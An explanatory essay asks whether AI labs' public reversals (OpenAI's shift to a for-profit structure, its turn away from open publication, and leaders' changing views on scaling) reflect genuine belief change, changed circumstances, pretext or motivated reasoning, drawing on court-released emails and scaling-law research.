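# Genuine belief change and rationalization in the reversals of AI labs

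## What counts as a reversal, and four ways to explain one

In March 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of the ChatGPT maker OpenAI, said of the company's early openness, "We were wrong" (Mollman, 2023, *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*). For this statement to report a changed belief, the people he meant by "we" must once have thought open release wise, and must have stopped thinking so because of something they learned in between.

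AI labs are the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Since 2015 their leaders have reversed public positions on publication, advertising, adult content, military work, regulation and the pace of development, often saying they had changed their minds. Critics have often replied that the new position was also more profitable. Even when the critics are right about that, the change of mind may have been real.

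A lab or its leader makes a reversal when it replaces a public position or policy with one that conflicts with it. Whether two positions conflict can depend on a single word. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced OpenAI's founding announcement on the day it came out. That copy called for AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words. The copy now on OpenAI's website lacks "safely". A lab that withholds a model it thinks is dangerous is reversing its position under the website's wording, but not under the 2015 wording.

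### The companies

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledged donations. OpenAI (2015) wrote that it aimed to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. In March 2019 it created a for-profit arm because it expected to spend billions of dollars on computing power and staff. OpenAI (2019) called the arm a "capped-profit" company. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit, whose board controlled both organizations.

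OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, when its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the owners' returns. All its owners now hold ordinary stock. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent, Microsoft holds roughly 27 percent, and other investors and current and former employees hold 47 percent. The Foundation still appoints the company's board. In June 2026 OpenAI, by then worth $852 billion, announced that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

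Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and his sister Daniela, its vice president of safety and policy, started Anthropic in 2021, and at least nine more OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). By 2023, Anthropic had raised billions from backers that included Google and Amazon, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). Shares in the company, a public benefit corporation, began trading on November 19, 2026, after an $81.3 billion offering that CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) described as the largest in history.

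Google DeepMind is part of a much larger business. DeepMind was founded in 2010 (Hassabis, *Announcing Google DeepMind*, 2023), and Google bought it in 2014 (SiliconANGLE, *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups*, 2023). In April 2023 Google's parent company, Alphabet, merged it with Google's Brain research team under Demis Hassabis. Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as an effort to keep from falling behind rivals. In its accounts for 2024, DeepMind (2025) describes its business as providing research and development services to other companies in the group. In its annual report for 2025, Alphabet likewise describes its most advanced models as serving its businesses. A decision about, say, advertising in a Google AI product is therefore unlikely to be DeepMind's alone.

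### Belief, value, policy and commitment

"OpenAI changed its mind" can mean that the lab changed a belief, a value, a policy, or a commitment. A belief is a view about what is true, for instance that larger models will be more capable. A value is a view about what matters, and how much. A policy is what the lab does, and a commitment is what it has promised others it will do.

OpenAI's 2019 announcement of its capped-profit arm includes all four within a few paragraphs. The company's beliefs about computing power had changed. It had "experienced firsthand" that the most dramatic AI systems use the most computing power, and had decided to grow much faster than its founders had planned. Its policy changed as a result, and it adopted a new legal structure open to investors. By the company's account, its values stayed the same, since the mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone would come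 before returns. It also made new commitments, including the cap on returns, the nonprofit's control, and documents in which every investor and employee accepted that the mission came first, even at the expense of their own financial stake.

Any one of these can change while the others stay the same. A researcher may come to believe that her model is more dangerous than she thought and still publish it, because she thinks outside scrutiny is worth the risk. A board may come to care more about revenue without changing any policies, if the existing ones already bring it in. A lab may stop publishing technical details because a competitor has started copying them, though its leaders believe and want the same things as before. A lab may also withdraw a promise never to run ads years before it runs any.

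The end of OpenAI's profit cap is close to that last case. The stated mission and the nonprofit's control survived the 2025 restructuring, but the limit on investors' returns did not. Whether OpenAI broke a commitment depends on whether the cap was a policy or a promise. In 2019 OpenAI reserved the right to "update our implementation as the world changes" and declared itself legally and personally bound to the mission. Read that way, the cap was a policy, and OpenAI had given notice that its policies might change. But the company had negotiated the cap with each investor in advance and had assigned any returns above it to the nonprofit, so the cap looks more like a promise than the general language suggests. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, valued the nonprofit's stake under the new arrangement at about $130 billion and noted that it would gain value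 as the company succeeded. Whether that stake is a fair exchange for the old claim on excess profits depends on money and values, not on whether anyone's beliefs about AI changed.

### The four explanations

Suppose a lab that once ruled out military customers signs a contract with a defense ministry, and its chief executive says the old policy was a mistake. Four explanations fit these facts.

The explanation most favorable to her is updating, which means changing a belief because of evidence, and by as much as the evidence warrants. Perhaps she had expected the models to make dangerous errors in military use, and well-run trials showed that they made few. Another possible explanation is changed circumstances, where the same beliefs and values lead to a new policy in a new situation. If she always thought that a lab should help its country in wartime, and war has broken out, she has not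 changed her mind, and "mistake" is the wrong word for the old policy.

Pretext is a stated reason that the speaker knows is not the real one. She says she signed the contract for national defense but knows she did it for the revenue. Motivated reasoning is sincere reasoning in which wanting a conclusion affects which evidence a person seeks, believes or scrutinizes. It is harder for others to detect, and often for the person doing it too. She wants the contract, so she reads encouraging trials charitably, sends discouraging ones back for another look, and ends up sincerely convinced.

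In everyday use, rationalization means justifying a decision with reasons found after it was made. The word covers more than one of these explanations. The reasons are a pretext if the speaker disbelieves them, and usually a product of motivated reasoning if she believes them.

The explanations lead to different expectations about what an investigator would find.

| Explanation | Private documents | Timing | Later conduct |
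|---|---|---|---|
| Updating | Staff give the same reasons as in public and discuss evidence on both sides | The change follows the evidence, whether or not money is at stake | Leaders accept the costly consequences of the new belief as well, and move again if the evidence does |
| Changed circumstances | Staff restate the old beliefs and values and discuss what is new in the situation | The change follows an outside event | The old policy returns if the old situation does |
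| Pretext | Staff give a reason that differs from the public one | The change follows a need, such as a funding gap, and the public reason appears late | Leaders drop the public reason once acting on it costs them something |
| Motivated reasoning | Staff give the same reasons as in public, but few people look for evidence against them | The change follows the interest, and most of the supporting evidence turns up around or after it | Leaders apply the new belief where it pays and demand more proof where it costs |

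Private documents are most useful for exposing pretext. They are much less useful for telling motivated reasoning from updating, because in both cases people say the same things in private as in public. An investigator has to look instead at how they treated inconvenient evidence. Such documents seldom become public without a lawsuit, and a lawsuit may end without a finding on motives. Musk sued to undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, but O'Brien reported that a judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after the jury found he had filed too late, which left OpenAI's reasons for converting unresolved.

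Timing has a different weakness, because evidence for a new position and an interest in adopting it often appear at the same time. When OpenAI's researchers learned that progress depended on computing power, they also learned that they needed a great deal of money.

Several explanations can hold at once. In 2019 OpenAI's leaders wrote that experience had changed their view of how much computing power they would need, and that they therefore needed more capital. They also wrote that the new structure would let them attract employees with "startup-like equity", so some of the people judging the evidence on computing power stood to gain from one answer. The announcement doesn't show that this swayed anyone. If it did, the evidence might have justified part of the shift, and the wish for that answer might have accounted for the rest. Two executives can also support the same decision for different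 reasons, with one persuaded by the evidence and the other using the first one's argument as a pretext. Asking whether the reversal would have happened without a given cause is usually more productive than looking for the single true cause.

### Whose mind changed

A company has no single mind to change. In November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive with Sutskever's help. Within days, Sutskever said that he deeply regretted his part and threatened to quit unless the board resigned (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). That week, the board and the people who wanted it gone would have given different answers about what OpenAI believed about its own leadership.

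Some of these divisions are written into company charters. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, a company owned by the founders casts 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. A separate trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects most of the directors. Employees hold a class of stock that carries votes only on certain questions, and outside shareholders also vote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads these terms as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. A policy at such a company can change because one group has gained power relative to another.

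An organization's average belief can also change because different people join, rise or leave, with no individual changing their mind. This is called a selection effect. The departures that produced Anthropic are a likely example. Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* quotes a Financial Times report that they followed differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. In an invented example, 40 people in a staff of 100 oppose a plan. If 11 of the 40 leave, opposition drops to about 33 percent, though everyone still thinks what they thought before. When a leader later says "we were wrong", some of the people in that "we" may never have held the old view.

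### How much a profitable conclusion proves

Weighing one explanation against another calls for some way of saying how far a piece of evidence should move an observer. Bayes' rule supplies it. In the form that the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule*, part of a guide to forensic evidence, gives for comparing two possibilities A and B after observing E, the rule is:

posterior odds of A to B = (probability of E if A ÷ probability of E if B) × prior odds of A to B

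Prior odds are the odds before the observation, and posterior odds are the odds after it. The fraction in the middle is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the observation is under one explanation as under another.

Say a colleague phones in sick on a sunny Friday. From his record, you think he is four times as likely to be ill as to be pretending, so the prior odds are 4 to 1. On Monday he comes in sunburned. You put the chance of a sunburn at perhaps 5 percent if he was ill and 50 percent if he was at the beach. The likelihood ratio is 5 ÷ 50, or one tenth, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives 4 to 10. He was probably pretending, but there is still about a 29 percent chance that he was ill. Another observer might use other numbers. The rule determines only how the starting probabilities should change and, as the Dundee guide points out, does not make them objective.

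Now suppose a lab's leaders have adopted a conclusion that makes the lab money, and the rival explanations are motivated reasoning and updating. Motivated reasoners would reach such a conclusion, say, 90 percent of the time. The strength of the evidence depends on how often honest inquirers would reach it too. If they would do so 60 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and an observer who began at even odds should move only slightly, to 3 to 2, or a 60 percent chance of motivated reasoning. If honest inquirers would reach it only 10 percent of the time, the ratio is 9, and the same observer should end at 90 percent.

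This kind of evidence has limited strength. Motivated reasoners reach the conclusion with probability at most 1, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1 divided by the probability that honest inquirers reach it. If honest inquirers would have reached the conclusion at least half the time, the fact that it benefits the lab can at most double the odds of motivated reasoning. To make a stronger case, an accuser has to show that the conclusion was a poor reading of the evidence at the time, or produce something else, such as a private memo.

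Weak evidence can add up if each piece is independent. Five independent profitable reversals with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would together multiply the odds by about 7.6. But reversals are often not independent. OpenAI explained both its 2019 and its 2025 restructuring partly by the need to raise capital, and two decisions that follow from the same need provide little more evidence than one.

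## Updating on evidence and the rise of the scaling hypothesis

OpenAI said in 2019 that it needed billions of dollars because experience had taught it how much computing power advanced AI would take. This reason rests on the scaling hypothesis, the claim that larger models trained on more data with more computing power keep gaining general ability. It has more technical evidence behind it than most reasons AI labs have given for changing course, but it also helped OpenAI raise money.

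The scaling hypothesis has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, as the pseudonymous writer Gwern stated it in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), researchers who have found a network design that works at any size can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behavior will emerge without anyone designing it. In the weak form, researchers must still invent the right algorithms one by one, for memory, exploration and so on, and computing power helps them find each one and scale it up. A lab needs a great deal of computing power under either form, but buying more of it is the main thing a lab should do only under the strong form.

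### Who believed it

Sutskever held something like the weak form at first. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of court exhibits and emails that OpenAI itself published, includes a February 2016 message in which he told Musk that nobody could yet build human-level AI because the field lacked key ideas. He wrote that massive clusters of computers were worth having, but "they play a less important role". By June 2017 he was writing that 95 percent of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. A month later he added that if computers were too slow, no amount of cleverness would produce AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the work people do).

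He explained that a large cluster used to be useful only for running many experiments side by side, so a university lab could still compete with Google. Engineers had since learned to use hundreds of processors for one experiment, which could then be 100 times larger than a single machine could run in similar time. Google had used about 100 times the usual computing power to automate the design of an image classifier, and Facebook had trained an image model on 256 processors with almost no loss of efficiency. OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota 2 improved as the team gave it more processors.

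This is close to what updating should look like. Sutskever had put the old view in writing, he named developments relevant to it, and he privately gave colleagues the same reasons that OpenAI later gave the public. But he had not adopted the strong form. In the July email he still thought several key ideas were missing, and he expected researchers to find them once they had the hardware.

Amodei says he went further while at OpenAI. In *Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described an internal memo, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", in which he argued that clever new methods matter very little. In his view, the factors that mattered were computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training objective that can keep scaling, and two technical conditions that keep the calculations numerically stable.

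He places the memo in 2017 but also says that OpenAI's first GPT model had just come out, which happened in June 2018, so his dates are slightly off. His work from the period is better evidence that he believed in scaling early, since he guided the research that produced OpenAI's scaling laws. But he was less certain at the time than the memo's title suggests. He told Patel that when he first saw the effect in language models in 2019, he gave it about a 50 percent chance of holding up.

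Most of the field was more doubtful. Gwern judged in 2020 that neither DeepMind nor Google Brain believed in scaling the way Sutskever and Amodei did, and that DeepMind held only the weak form of the scaling hypothesis. Gwern had been a skeptic too, and had expected the gains to fade by the time models reached 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. If convenient beliefs are suspect, the doubters' beliefs were suspect as well, because university researchers could not afford large training runs and DeepMind, funded by Google, could work through the problem slowly.

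### The evidence from 2018 to 2026

In May 2018, OpenAI's *AI and compute* reported that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. This showed how much computing power labs were using, but not how much it had improved their systems, because algorithms and data had also improved over the same years. The trend also stalled almost as soon as OpenAI published it. According to *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, computing power for the largest runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, whereas at the old rate it would have doubled about ten times.

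GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, followed in February 2019. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word on web pages linked from Reddit. Amodei recalled giving a model from this period a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, a rough form of statistical regression that nobody had trained it to do. He credits this ability to the breadth of the data as well as the size of the model. Earlier models had been trained on narrow collections such as fiction, and what they learned did not carry over well to other kinds of text.

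The first precise statement of the relationship came in January 2020 from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained language models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and measured each model's loss, a number that is lower when the model predicts text better. When neither data nor training time was the bottleneck, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N as a power law:

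L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 ÷ N)^0.076

The formula gives a loss of about 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. This corresponds, on average, to choosing among 10 equally likely options for the next piece of text. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, which lowers it to about 2.19 and the number of options to about 9.

The gains are therefore predictable, but each one takes more resources than the last. When a lab divides computing power optimally between model size and data, the exponent for computing power is only 0.050, so ten times the computing power lowers the loss by about 11 percent. Halving the loss would take 2^20 (roughly a million) times as much, if the law held that far.

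Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their scaling laws would contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and so must fail by then. They also left open whether a lower loss would make models better at useful tasks. People who only wanted a case for investment would have had little reason to publish either point.

OpenAI's GPT-3, announced in May 2020, partly settled the question about useful tasks. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and its loss fell about as far as the earlier results predicted. It could also translate, do some arithmetic and unscramble words after seeing a few examples in its instructions, with no further training. Nobody Gwern knew of had predicted which abilities would appear at which size. After GPT-3, Gwern wrote of the early believers, "I was wrong and they were right." This testimony is useful because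 Gwern had no lab to finance.

Others still expected reductions in loss to stop mattering. *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that larger models would be good for many things but not "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. That prediction has failed. By early 2026, according to Amodei, models were writing 90 percent of the code at Anthropic.

In March 2022, DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) corrected the scaling laws without overturning them. The researchers trained more than 400 models to find how a lab should divide a fixed budget of computing power between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised that a lab with ten times the budget make its model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about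 3.2.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the difference between their results and those of Kaplan and colleagues to a flaw in the earlier method. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same training schedule for every model and taken readings partway through, which made short runs look worse than they would have under a schedule of the right length. To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same amount of computing power as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text and outperformed Gopher across a wide range of tests. The ideal ratio of text to parameters is not fixed, however, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) cites later work in which it was lower for better data.

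This result carries extra weight because DeepMind had been among the doubters, by Gwern's account, and did not depend on outside investors. The labs' acceptance of the result is much weaker evidence about their honesty. It was easy for them to accept because they could follow the new advice and still believe they needed more computing power.

In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that larger training runs on text were still improving models. Patel had pointed out that there was no publicly known scaling law for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. Amodei answered that it now showed the same pattern, with scores on mathematics contests and many other tasks rising in proportion to the logarithm of training time. Patel then raised a version of the computer scientist Rich Sutton's objection that a system with the core of human learning would not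 need billions of dollars of data and custom practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet. Amodei agreed that people learn from far fewer words than models do and called this a genuine puzzle, but guessed that it would not matter.

Amodei has an interest in this answer, but the general claim no longer depends on his word. Models have kept gaining general ability as labs have trained them with more computing power and data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still teaches both sets of scaling laws, and Fortune (2026) put investment by the large cloud companies at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The strong form of the claim is harder to judge, because reinforcement learning and better data change the method as well as the scale. Amodei's list of seven factors has room for these changes, which makes his version difficult to refute.

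### What OpenAI knew in 2017

Most of this evidence arrived too late to explain why OpenAI wanted a new structure. On July 13, 2017, Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, reported that he and Sutskever agreed with Musk that a nonprofit might no longer be the right form. Eight days later, Brockman proposed a for-profit company starting in 2018. The compute analysis, GPT-2, the scaling laws, GPT-3 and Chinchilla had not yet appeared. When OpenAI announced the capped-profit arm in March 2019, it had the compute analysis and a month-old GPT-2, but the scaling laws were still ten months away.

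The leaders did have evidence in 2017, but it came from games, image recognition and advances in linking processors together. In *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, OpenAI (2024) says it realized in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars, and in another 2024 post it says billions per year. The earliest emails it has published in support are from June and July 2017 and contain lower figures. Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. He expected spending to grow exponentially and thought AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware in all.

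The emails support the claim that OpenAI needed billions in total. The claim that it needed billions every year appears later, in a December 2018 message from Musk. There may be other documents. OpenAI chose which emails to publish on its site while defending itself against Musk, and Musk's side had its own reasons for choosing what went into the court record.

Sutskever was right about computing power, which counts in his favor. Suppose that well-founded forecasts of this kind come true 60 percent of the time and wishful ones 20 percent. A success then triples the odds that the forecast was well founded. But the other forecasts in the same email count too, and two of them failed. Sutskever wrote that robotics should be completely solved within three years, and that OpenAI would completely solve adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a model, by the end of August.

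Some ideas in the 2019 structure also predate the argument about computing power. Altman proposed "startup-like compensation" for the staff of a nonprofit in May 2015, before OpenAI existed. Musk suggested an ordinary corporation alongside a nonprofit that November. These ideas did not come from the need for capital, though that need may have led OpenAI to act on them.

### From scale to a for-profit company

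The path from the scaling hypothesis to OpenAI's new structure has five steps:

1. Scale works.
2. Scale needs capital.
3. Capital needs investors.
4. Investors need a for-profit arm.
5. The limits OpenAI set at its founding must loosen.

The technical evidence supports the claim that scale works and shows how quickly the cost rises. How much capital a lab needs also depends on its goals. Sutskever's plan called for the best AI results every year and "an overwhelming hardware advantage". A lab that studied the safety of other companies' models could have operated with far less capital. OpenAI considered that role inadequate, and wrote in the draft of its 2018 charter that it had to be at the cutting edge because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Scaling laws cannot confirm this strategic judgment.

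In September 2017, OpenAI's leaders disagreed about whether the capital had to come from investors. Brockman and Sutskever thought a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, while Altman saw a clear path only to tens of millions. Altman also said that Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. He mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky had not committed to anything. Even Altman's lower figure would have paid for the hardware in Sutskever's plan for the following year, though it would not have kept up with exponential growth for long.

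Donations then began to look less promising. Musk said on September 20, 2017 that he would stop funding OpenAI until its leaders committed to staying, and he left the board the following February. The nonprofit had announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015 but, by its own account, received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. To that extent the new structure was a response to changed circumstances, since OpenAI had lost the donor who once promised to cover whatever others did not. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that people would donate but that there was "very large appetite for investments", and he wrote in the same email that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit.

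The capital OpenAI sought through its for-profit arm was for the larger systems it expected to build, so the case for raising it depended heavily on the forecast about scale. OpenAI was not about to run out of money when it created the arm. Altman told Musk in December 2018 that it should have enough for about two years even with aggressive growth, though that figure may have included money from its first investors.

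The leaders considered other sources as well:

- **Government.** Brockman's July 2017 plan ended with a "government project", after the for-profit stage, with two question marks for a date. The published emails contain no estimate of what a government might have paid.
- **Tesla.** Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, argued in January 2018 that OpenAI should attach itself to the carmaker and live off its revenue. Musk agreed. OpenAI says that its team did not want to work at Tesla, and Sutskever and Brockman had already objected that Tesla owed its shareholders the highest possible return.
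- **Tokens.** OpenAI explored an initial coin offering, a public sale of digital tokens. Members of its safety team raised concerns, Musk refused to support it, and OpenAI dropped the idea.
- **Cheap computing.** In 2016 Microsoft offered $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. Discounts like this lowered the bill, but they left OpenAI dependent on a supplier with AI ambitions of its own.

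Karpathy's argument is the most revealing of these. He suspected that computing power was necessary for AGI and "possibly even sufficient", a stronger claim than Sutskever had made. He concluded from this that OpenAI should join the company he worked for, and Musk reached the same conclusion about the company he ran. OpenAI's leaders believed much the same about computing power but concluded that OpenAI should raise its own money and stay independent. The belief about computing power gave no reason to prefer one plan over the other, and each side's plan suited its own position.

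Investors looking for a return would almost by definition want a for-profit arm, but not all of OpenAI's potential investors were mainly after a return. In March 2018 Altman was discussing an investment with four or five large companies that seemed willing to take part "just for access reasons", according to notes written for Musk by Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk's. OpenAI could perhaps have offered such companies a contract for early use of its technology instead of shares, though it is unclear whether that would have raised enough money.

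The technical evidence is least useful for explaining how far the founding limits had to loosen. Altman's March 2018 proposal capped returns at 50 times the investment. A year later, the cap for the first investors was 100 times. Nothing learned about neural networks in between is a reason to prefer one number to the other, and bargaining with investors is a likelier explanation. In June 2015, Altman had wanted researchers' financial upside to be unrelated to what they built, to remove some of the conflict of interest, but the 2019 structure gave employees a stake in OpenAI itself. Other safeguards survived. Only a minority of the board could hold financial stakes, and those members could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

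There is direct evidence that money affected the leaders' thinking about control. On September 20, 2017, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk and Altman that they had let "the idea of financial return" two or three years away drive their decisions. This was why, they wrote, they had not objected to terms that could have given Musk control over AGI. They called the attitude wrong and raised the objection even though it might cost them both partners, and Musk broke off the talks within minutes. Their admission is about who would run the company, and does not show that money affected what they believed about computing power. It does show that their judgment could be sound on the technical question and compromised on the structural one in the same summer. (Musk's lawyers later drew on Brockman's private journal as well, selectively according to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*.)

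Other labs accepted the same premise but ended up with different structures. DeepMind trained Gopher and Chinchilla inside Google, which could pay for them out of its other businesses. Anthropic's founders set up a company that could take investment from the start, so it had no nonprofit limits to loosen. Gwern argued that OpenAI had to change its corporate form to scale because it lacked a large endowment or a patron like Google. This is right, but the argument depends on the lack of a patron as much as on scaling.

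### The same test for Sutskever and Amodei

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a much smaller lab. He has since said that simply scaling up training on text is reaching its limits and that progress again depends on new ideas. This view fits his interest just as the earlier one fit OpenAI's, because a lab with less computing power than its rivals can compete better, and attract money and staff more easily, if the main constraint is ideas.

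Sutskever's earlier views also suited OpenAI's situation at the time. In 2016, when OpenAI was tiny next to Google and competing for researchers, he thought top people and their ideas mattered more than computing clusters. In 2017, when OpenAI was considering how to raise a great deal of money, he thought computing power was decisive. If the convenience of his 2017 view is a sign of motivated reasoning, so is the convenience of the other two.

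But his belief may have come first. A researcher who comes to believe that ideas are scarce has a good reason to start a small lab, and his belief will then match his interest even though the interest didn't produce it. Doubts he expressed while still at OpenAI, where they were less convenient, would support this reading. The compatibility of his earlier and later views also counts in his favor. He said in 2017 that both hardware and new ideas were necessary, and he has mainly changed his mind about which of them is holding the field back.

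Amodei's confidence has grown along with his financial stake. He gave scaling even odds in 2019, and in 2026 he put the chance of AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90 percent. In between, he started a company whose revenue, by his account, grew from about $100 million in 2023 to at least $9 billion in 2025. The evidence also improved greatly over those years, so an honest observer would expect his confidence to rise.

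Amodei's spending is a better test, because acting on the belief could cost him money. Fortune reported that Anthropic's spending plans were more cautious than those of the large cloud companies because, Amodei said, even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company. His caution is consistent with the belief, since a 90 percent chance of something within ten years is a poor guide to next year's revenue, but it is also consistent with wanting more proof once the belief became expensive to act on.

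## Public and private reasons in OpenAI's turn against open publication

OpenAI's need for capital gave it a reason to have something to sell, but its leaders long attributed its growing secrecy to the danger of powerful AI. Musk has called that explanation false. His lawsuit and OpenAI's defense against it made many of the leaders' private messages public, so readers can compare their private reasons with their public ones.

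Giving one true reason and leaving out others is easy to confuse with giving a pretext, which is a reason the speaker knows is not the real one. Suppose a restaurant owner who loses money on Mondays stops opening that day and tells customers that her staff need the rest. If concern for the staff influenced her decision, she has given a true reason and left out another, but if she knows it had no influence, she has given a pretext.

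She may also care about her staff but would have closed on Mondays anyway because of the money. Her stated reason is then sincere but made no difference to her decision, and customers who rely on it will wrongly expect her to reopen on Mondays once she hires more people. We can test how much a stated reason mattered by watching whether the policy changes when the reason becomes weaker or stronger.

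### What OpenAI published and withheld

A lab can publish the data it used to train a model, a description of how it built the model, or the model's weights, the trained parameters that let others run and modify it. OpenAI made different choices for each of its best-known language models.

| Model | Technical description | Weights | Main reasons OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Published | Small version in February, full version in November | Possible misuse |
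| GPT-3 (2020) | Published, including the model's size | Withheld, with paid access | Revenue, running costs, control over misuse |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Withheld | Withheld | Competition and safety |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Design published, training data withheld | Published | Wider access to American AI |

### The founding promise and the 2016 email

In its founding announcement of December 2015, OpenAI said it would share any patents with the world and "freely collaborate" with other institutions. Musk publicly defended this on safety grounds. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* quoted him as saying the best defense against misuse was to let as many people as possible have AI, so that no small group would have "AI superpower".

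The founders privately discussed limits on openness before they announced OpenAI. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman proposed to Musk in June 2015 that they have "an ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source and which to keep back, and Musk agreed. Three weeks before the announcement, Altman planned a bylaw requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. The announcement hinted at such limits only with the word "safely".

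On January 2, 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court record wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Sutskever replied within the hour that the critics were worried about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system becomes vastly more capable in a short time. If safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, he explained, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build the unsafe kind.

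He agreed, and wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to be less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

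Recruitment was a pressing problem at the time. Musk had told Altman that the whole point of the founding announcement was to attract top talent. OpenAI initially offered each member of its founding team $175,000 a year, while Facebook had verbally offered one of them, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million. OpenAI could not match such salaries, but it could offer researchers a good cause and the freedom to publish.

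The email therefore casts more doubt on the motives for OpenAI's early openness than on those for its later secrecy. In it, Sutskever gave only one reason for sharing everything, and the public never heard it. But at least some of the founders believed the public reason. In June 2015, Altman had told Musk privately that spreading AI among individuals seemed the safest future, which is close to what Musk later said in public. The founders seem to have had at least two real reasons for openness and to have publicized the nobler one.

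They disclosed part of their plan to share less. In March 2016 a fact-checker at the magazine WIRED asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted a reply, which Musk approved, saying that doing so was the best approach for the short term but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. He promised that OpenAI would always give away the benefits of its research, and he did not mention recruitment.

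### From the charter to a paid product

By January 2018 the founders were privately less enthusiastic about publishing. Brockman told Musk that OpenAI did not "encourage paper writing", two years after it had promised to strongly encourage publication. He may have meant only that he preferred code and demonstrations, which the founding announcement also counted as publication. In the same email he wanted researchers to see OpenAI as a place that provided public goods and kept other labs "honest and open" by its example. He listed this under the "moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's biggest tool.

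On the same day, Karpathy argued against openness in a message to Musk, saying that if OpenAI published its research but could not seriously compete with Google, it might be helping Google "for free", because Google could copy any advance and apply it at a larger scale. Musk forwarded the message to Sutskever and Brockman within hours.

Two months later Altman sent Musk a draft of OpenAI's charter, its statement of principles. The draft committed the company to providing public goods, which at that time included publishing most of its research, and warned that "safety and security concerns" would reduce publication later. It did not mention competition as a reason to publish less, although OpenAI's leaders had already seen Karpathy's commercial argument for secrecy. But nothing in the emails shows that he had persuaded them, and Sutskever had given the safety reason privately in 2016, when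 OpenAI had no product to protect.

The first major test was GPT-2, whose full version OpenAI withheld in February 2019 because people might use it to produce deceptive text in bulk. WIRED's *The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public* contrasted the decision with the founders' aim of making discoveries and giving them away. OpenAI's leaders also described the decision as a dry run, meant to put a norm for not sharing in place before models became more dangerous. The company released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

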